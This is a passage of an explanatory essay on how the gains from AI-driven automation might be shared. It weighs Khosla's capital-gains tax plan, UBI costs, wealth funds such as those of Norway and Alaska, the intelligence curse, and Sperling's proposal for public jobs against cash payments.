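The investor Vinod Khosla forecasts perhaps 50 percent unemployment or underemployment by about 2035. He and Harris discussed a "trillion-dollar policy framework" for sharing the gains from AI in *When Robots Take Over* (2026). Khosla expects many services to become almost free and people to run small businesses instead of holding jobs. He also worries that politics will block AI before these benefits arrive. Harris asked about the wealth going to investors first.

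Khosla is one of those investors. He put money into OpenAI early, so he has a financial interest in persuading the public to let AI replace jobs, and near-free services are an attractive reason to do so. But he also wants a higher tax on capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets, which would cost him money. In Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he proposes taxing these gains at the same rates as wages and using the revenue to abolish income tax for anyone who earns less than $100,000, starting in 2030.

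By Khosla's count, about 123 million people would stop paying income tax. This would help a bookkeeper whose wages had fallen, but not one with no wages to tax. The tax cut suits the early years of automation, when most people still have jobs. For later years, he has mentioned UBI, free services and a national wealth fund modelled on the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. He was still writing up the details in March 2026.

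Khosla's capital gains tax might also raise less than he hopes. Investors owe the tax only when they sell, and under American law their heirs never pay it on gains made before the owner's death. Allowing for both, Dynan and colleagues assume that the richest fifth of households effectively pay about 9 percent. Even a much higher official rate could still raise little from people who never sell.

A trillion dollars a year would come to about $3,700 for each of America's roughly 270 million adults, less than a third of the Freedom Dividend. But Khosla told Fortune that by 2040, $30,000 and maybe even $10,000 will buy much more than $100,000 buys today. At those prices, the Freedom Dividend would pay for a very comfortable life.

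But falling prices would also shrink the tax revenue that pays for the basic income. If prices fell by 90 percent and people bought three times as much, total spending would be 30 percent of what it is now, and a 10 percent VAT would raise $900 per adult instead of $3,000. That $900 would buy three times as much as $3,000 does today, because people would be producing and buying three times as much. Lower prices alone wouldn't help the government pay for anything, and they would hurt people with mortgages, who would still owe the same number of dollars. Khosla concedes that housing is the hardest thing to make cheap.

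### Lump sums, wealth taxes and public ownership

Two of Harris's other guests suggested giving or taking the money all at once. The sociologist Jack Goldstone preferred a grant of about $50,000 after a year or two of public service. He thought people would waste monthly payments but might use a large sum to buy a home, pay for college or start a business. The Kenyan results partly support this view. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so the grants would cost around $200 billion a year if everyone took part, a small fraction of what the Freedom Dividend would cost.

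Goldstone's grant is meant to get people started in the economy, though, and $50,000, a little over four years of Yang's payments, wouldn't support a 50-year-old for the rest of her life. A new business also needs customers who can't get the same thing more cheaply from a machine. The 5 percent wealth tax that Daniel Markovits proposed, and Harris endorsed in 2020, was also a one-time measure, meant for an emergency. Even if it raised $3 trillion, it would fund the Freedom Dividend for only a year.

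If AI permanently reduces work, a basic income would need permanent revenue, and Dynan and colleagues offer a way to judge how much there might be. They consider four scenarios for the American economy over 30 years. In the mildest, AI speeds up growth and everyone gains in proportion to their existing income. In the second, only the richest fifth gain. The third adds job losses, leaving 2 percent of workers unemployed or out of the labour force. In the most extreme, AI puts 6 percent out of work, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth.

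Even that last future is much milder than Khosla's 50 percent. It shows that federal debt depends on how much of the growth the government collects as well as on how fast the economy grows. Output grows much faster than in the milder futures and ends up 35 percent higher than without AI. Yet federal debt is no lower than in the future where the richest fifth gain from both wages and capital. This is because the economists assume that the government collects only about 15 percent of new income when it comes from capital, compared with about 26 percent when the rich receive it partly as wages.

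They also estimate that a UBI of $15,000 a year for every person, children included, would cost more than $5 trillion, or roughly 16 percent of American output. That is nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest. In their most extreme scenario, AI has added only 9 percent to output after ten years and 21 percent after twenty. If the payment kept pace with the rest of the economy, even taxing away all the gains from AI wouldn't cover it in the first decade. After thirty years, the payment would take about 60 percent of those gains. Cutting other benefits would lower the bill, but would bring back the problem of poor people losing more than they gain.

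Harris's best case would produce far more wealth than this, easily enough to pay $15,000 a person. The difficult period comes before that, when many people have lost their wages and the machines haven't yet made the country rich enough to replace those wages. Faster job losses without faster growth would make this period worse.

Public ownership of company shares could bring in more money than taxes do. Companies try to reduce their taxable profits so that more is left for shareholders, and the government could be one of those shareholders. It could hold the shares in a national fund or put them into an account for each citizen. Dynan and colleagues point out that it would also be harder for a later Congress to give away shares than to cut a tax rate.

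The timing of the fund's purchases matters too, for the reason behind Harris's question to Khosla. Once investors expect AI to take over most work, share prices will already reflect the expected profits, and a fund that buys then will pay existing shareholders for much of the gain it hoped to share. Buying earlier means investing in private companies, some of which will fail. The government could avoid paying for shares by taxing companies in shares instead of cash, as some legal scholars have proposed for AI firms, but it would first have to decide which companies count as AI firms.

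## Whether politics could share the gains in time

Any of these plans would need a legislature to pass it, and Harris doubts one would act soon enough. In the December 2025 year-end episode of Making Sense, his interviewer had grown less worried about AI, reasoning that people would deal quickly with such a big problem. Harris then gave a new version of his best case, in which Netflix could make a perfect summer film on a laptop for $14, with a star who looks 32 for the rest of his life. Nobody would shoot, edit or cater it, and Harris asked where the economy around such a film would be.

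The example illustrates job loss better than extreme inequality. The film crew would lose its income, but Netflix might not keep the savings, because anyone with $14 could make a rival film. Viewers would get much of the benefit through lower prices. A company would grow very rich only if it controlled something that rivals couldn't copy, such as the software or the audience.

The interviewer asked whether the government would step in and reset the economy. Harris said that would be amazing, but he saw "nothing in our history or in the present" to suggest that Americans were capable of it. He argued that they would first have to agree on what makes a good life, and said that half favour UBI and half oppose it.

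Governments have a better record than Harris allows. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, writes that the upheaval of the industrial revolution raised the threat of socialist revolution, and that every advanced economy built a welfare state to prevent it. In 2020, Congress approved cheques for most American households within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns. But Britain had factories for more than a century before it introduced unemployment insurance in 1911, and Congress borrowed the pandemic money for what it hoped would be a short emergency. Neither case shows much of the foresight Harris was talking about.

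He is less convincing about the need for agreement. A tax needs a majority in the legislature, and the people who vote for it can have different ideas of a good life. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, reports a poll by the Democratic research firm Blue Rose in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to answer AI unemployment by creating good jobs. Only 17 percent preferred direct income support, far fewer than Harris's half. But 49 percent favoured a special tax on those who profit from AI, so it may be easier to agree on raising the money than on handing it out as cash.

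Harris was just as gloomy about relations between countries. He imagined that China had built the perfect AI system first and could keep all the gains, and he put the chances that the United States would bomb China at 50-50. He gave no basis for that number. It seems high, because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an American president would have to be sure that China had won and that bombing could reverse that.

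Harris would prefer an alliance of democracies that could threaten to move its supply chains out of China and plunge the country back into poverty. He blames Donald Trump more than anyone for making such an alliance impossible. The threat might work today, but it would weaken in Harris's scenario, because a country whose machines can make almost anything needs foreign customers much less.

### "Redistribution is the end game"

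Harris was more hopeful in an earlier interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. *Sam Harris*, a hostile write-up on the conservative news site The Daily Wire, quotes him at length. He told Rogan that a society like America's can't have several trillionaires living behind razor wire while huge numbers of people are out of work. He called redistribution "the end game" because the richest would at some point realise they had to spread the wealth, or people would turn up at their compounds with "their AR-15s or their pitchforks."

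He also wanted "a new ethic and politics" in which a person's claim on existence wouldn't depend on doing work that somebody would pay for. He thought a "hangover from Calvinism" stood in the way, by which he meant the feeling that neither you nor your neighbour should take handouts.

The two interviews are compatible if the gains are shared late. In December 2025 Harris doubted that Americans would act in advance, while he told Rogan what the rich would do once they were frightened. Both could be true if the country does nothing for ten years and then passes a basic income in a panic. In This Week in Startups' *Sam Harris on good possible outcome w/ AI* (2017), he left the question open, saying that society needs to figure out how to redistribute wealth as machines take over jobs.

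Harris's tone changed, though. He had given Rogan a reason to expect a tolerable outcome, but in December 2025 he offered none. Help that came late would also be inadequate for a family with three months of savings.

The pitchfork argument also has a gap. Each trillionaire would be safer if the others paid to calm the public, so none has much reason to pay alone. They would have to support a tax on all of them, but a rich man who fears a mob may prefer to buy more razor wire. His choice depends on whether sharing costs more than protection, and AI could make protection very cheap.

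Harris came close to this point in April 2026, when Tristan Harris was his guest. In the transcript from The Singju Post, he mocks wealthy men who have hired Navy SEALs to guard their bunkers and expect to control these guards until the end of time. Human guards can change sides, but an aligned robot guard, by definition, does what its owner intends. A trillionaire therefore has less to fear from his own security as engineers get better at solving the alignment problem.

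### The intelligence curse

Tristan Harris raised a more general version of this worry in the same conversation, and Sam Harris had already read the essay it came from. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn money for them, as workers and taxpayers, and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or rebelling. Technology companies, for example, used to do their engineers' laundry because engineers were hard to replace. The intelligence curse is the idea that states and firms that earn their wealth from AI lose their reasons to invest in people or answer to them.

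Drago and Laine apply this to teachers. Even if parents still want a human teacher, they write, nobody in power will have an incentive to fund the school, because educated children will no longer grow into valuable taxpayers. That conclusion is too hasty for a democracy, where parents vote. AI would immediately remove the financial reason to fund schools, but politicians would still have a political reason to fund them for as long as elections continued.

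The intelligence curse is modeled on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Tristan Harris said that a government that gets its money from a mine would rather invest in the mine than in its people. Sam Harris added that even resource-rich countries that succeed can be places you wouldn't want to live. He said Saudi Arabia, for example, could be highly repressive because it didn't have to respond to its people's needs.

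His example matters for UBI because it distinguishes sharing money from sharing power. A government could pay everyone a comfortable income and still ignore them. The Daily Wire complained that Harris never asked how much government control people would tolerate. That complaint has some force here, because someone whose entire income comes from the state takes a large risk by opposing it.

### When countries share their oil

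Oil states differ in how widely they share their revenue. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under one autocrat. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

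Eibl and Hertog think rulers share as much as they need to stay in power. Oman fits, since Sultan Qaboos took the throne in 1970 during a rebellion in the south and had good reason to win people over. This gives some support to Harris's pitchfork argument, and also suggests that how much rulers share depends on how threatened they are.

Drago and Laine propose a warning sign of the intelligence curse: government revenue that starts to look like an oil state's. Taxes on companies brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But Norway and Congo get nearly the same result on this test, even though Norway has some of the highest living standards in the world and almost three-quarters of people in Congo live on less than $2.15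 a day.

Norway already had free elections, working courts and a national pension system when it struck oil in 1969. It set up its oil fund in 1990, and the fund now helps to pay for public services instead of paying citizens directly. Alaskans voted to create their fund in 1976, a year before the pipeline opened and large oil revenues began to arrive. Alaska is therefore a fair answer to Harris's "nothing in our history", because American voters, who are not known for supporting redistribution, agreed to save a windfall before they had it.

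The gains from AI would be harder to share than those from oil, because the oil in Alaska and Norway was largely public property. Alaska's government owned the land under its largest oil field, and Norway's had claimed the seabed. Private companies own the leading AI systems, so a government would have to tax those companies or buy stakes in them. Even Alaska's dividend was not secure. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 payment roughly in half to help balance the budget.

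### Would the threat of revolt still work?

Workers have usually been able to put pressure on the rich by striking, or by rioting and hoping that the soldiers sent to stop them would refuse to shoot. If machines did both the work and the policing, strikes would achieve nothing and riots would achieve much less. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, expects that elites would then have no incentive to support a basic income and some incentive to undo older reforms such as public education. He presents this scenario as an unlikely extreme, and it requires capable robots as well as clever software.

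Caplan's hope for charity weighs somewhat against this, since the machines that make guards cheap would also make it cheap to be generous. Elections would also still exist, at least at first. But people would then depend on the owners' good will, or on institutions surviving when the owners had the means to weaken them.

The timing is awkward because people have the most bargaining power while employers still need most of them, which is also when unemployment is low and a basic income seems least urgent. By the time half the workforce has no work, the case for sharing the gains will be obvious, but people may have lost the power to insist on it. Voters could also use their power to slow AI down, which might give legislatures time to act. Khosla, an investor, fears such a slowdown, and StationLM quotes him as saying that the public likes AI about as much as it likes ISIS.

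Pressure from high unemployment does not always lead to sharing. Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that three years of 20 percent unemployment were enough to bring fascism to Germany. Unemployment in the United States reached 24.9 percent in 1933, but the country adopted the New Deal.

### Jobs or cheques

Gene Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, takes the New Deal as his model. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) objects that Silicon Valley promoted UBI as a way to cope with permanently higher joblessness when the goal should be to prevent it. He makes the same objection to newer plans for an "AI dividend," which would give every American an equal share of the gains in cash or stock. He agrees that the country would need to tax concentrated AI wealth, but thinks equal payments would use up the money that could create jobs.

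Franklin Roosevelt faced the same choice. His aides told him that writing cheques to the unemployed could cost much less than housing, feeding and supervising them on public works, but he chose public works anyway. Sperling adds that men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, one of the programmes, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. That is good evidence for the programme, but it doesn't show how the same men would have done with the same money and no job.

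In a longer essay, *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling lists work that the country already needs but doesn't pay for. American schools have one psychologist for every 1,127 students, for example, and there are only about 1.5 million skilled carers for the 8 to 16 million people with developmental and similar disabilities. He suggests funding or subsidising 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each.

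Sperling's plan would cost $1.5 trillion a year, half as much as Yang's Freedom Dividend, and employ about 12 percent of the American workforce. If AI eliminates one job in ten, Sperling's plan looks better than Yang's, because it gives the people who lost most a full salary and gives everyone else better schools and care. But if half the workforce needed such a job, it would cost about $6.4 trillion a year, more than twice as much as Yang's. Sperling says he is planning for a future in which AI doesn't end most human work. In Harris's best case, machines could also do many of the caring jobs, and the government would be paying people partly to keep them busy.

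Bruenig, who founded the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, doubts that any of this needs new policy. His article is subtitled "Stop overthinking this." The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* similarly argues that rich democracies already have taxes and safety nets, and that scarcity keeps them from being more generous. If automation makes the country richer, it can afford larger benefits. Governments already support tens of millions of people who don't work, including pensioners and people with disabilities. Few voters think people lose their right to exist when they retire, so Harris's new ethic already applies to anyone over about 67.

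The payment system would still need a new source of money. Social Security, the American pension system, gets most of its income from a tax on wages. If AI cut total wages in half, that revenue would fall by about half just as more people needed help. Congress could replace it with a tax on profits, but it might not do so in time.

Bruenig's approach also assumes that people without work mostly need an income. Sperling thinks they need the work itself, and points to the poor health, divorces and early deaths that follow long unemployment. This evidence can't show whether the harm comes from losing income or losing work, because unemployed people lose their wages and their standing at the same time.

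In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb separated the two with a German survey that questions the same people every year. They looked at those who went straight from unemployment into retirement. These people became substantially more satisfied with their lives, even though they had no job before or after. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little. The economists argue that retirement removes the shame of not working, because society expects a 60-year-old to work but not a pensioner.

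If they are right, some of the misery of unemployment comes from a social norm about who ought to be working, and that norm could change if most people were out of work. This would also be a reason to prefer a payment that everyone receives over one for people who can prove they have failed to find a job. But retirement also brings relief in other ways, because a pension is secure and a pensioner no longer has to apply for jobs or report to a job centre.

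An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh supports Sperling's view. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some refugees simple paid work and others the same amount of money without work. The work improved people's mental well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. Camps offer little else to do, so the effect would probably be smaller among people with money, hobbies and freedom of movement. But shame about being unemployed can't easily explain the effect, since joblessness was normal there. People seem to want something useful to do as well as a respectable reason for not having a job, and a monthly payment doesn't provide either.

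### What governments had enacted by December 2026

In late 2026, most of the plans under discussion in the United States were still proposals. Sperling wrote in November that political leaders were increasingly turning to an AI dividend, often through a national fund that would own shares in AI companies. The same month, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* urged lawmakers not to use uncertainty about the pace of job losses as an excuse for doing nothing. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, worked out the cost of insuring workers against disruption by AI. Such insurance would help people between jobs more than people with no prospect of one.

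Some measures already in law resemble parts of these plans, though they had other purposes. In July 2025, Congress created investment accounts for children and provided $1,000 for each American born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into funds that track the stock market, so these children will own a small share of any gains AI brings to American companies. Even if share prices rose tenfold by the time a child turned 18, her $1,000 would become $10,000, less than one year of the Freedom Dividend. In August 2025, the government also agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, but any profit belongs to the Treasury, and no law requires the government to pass it on to households.

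Norway has gone further without passing a new law. Its oil fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, and Nvidia and Microsoft are among its largest holdings, so part of the profit from AI already helps pay for Norwegian schools and hospitals.
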